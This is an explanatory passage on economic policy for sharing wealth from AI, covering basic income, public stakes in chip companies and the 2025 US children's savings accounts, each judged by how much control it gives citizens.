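Trammell and Ho list Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters of a basic income. In their ranking, a basic income gives people less control than any other option except charity. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for study, including national wealth funds with stakes in AI and taxes on tokens. The funds would make the state a part-owner, while the taxes would leave citizens dependent on the yearly budget.

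South Korea's Lee Jae-myung suggested in March 2025, three months before he became president, that the public might own 30 percent of a future Korean rival to the chipmaker Nvidia. The control this gave citizens would depend on whether they held the shares themselves or the state held them on their behalf.

The American government bought about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Americans receive no dividend from the stake. A government can therefore own part of a technology company without giving its citizens an income or much influence.

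The closest thing to universal basic capital in American law is a savings account for children, which Congress created in July 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that hold shares mainly in American companies. If the $1,000 grew by 5 percent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18, enough to yield roughly $100 a year. The child owns the investment, but the funds' managers normally cast the votes that come with the shares.
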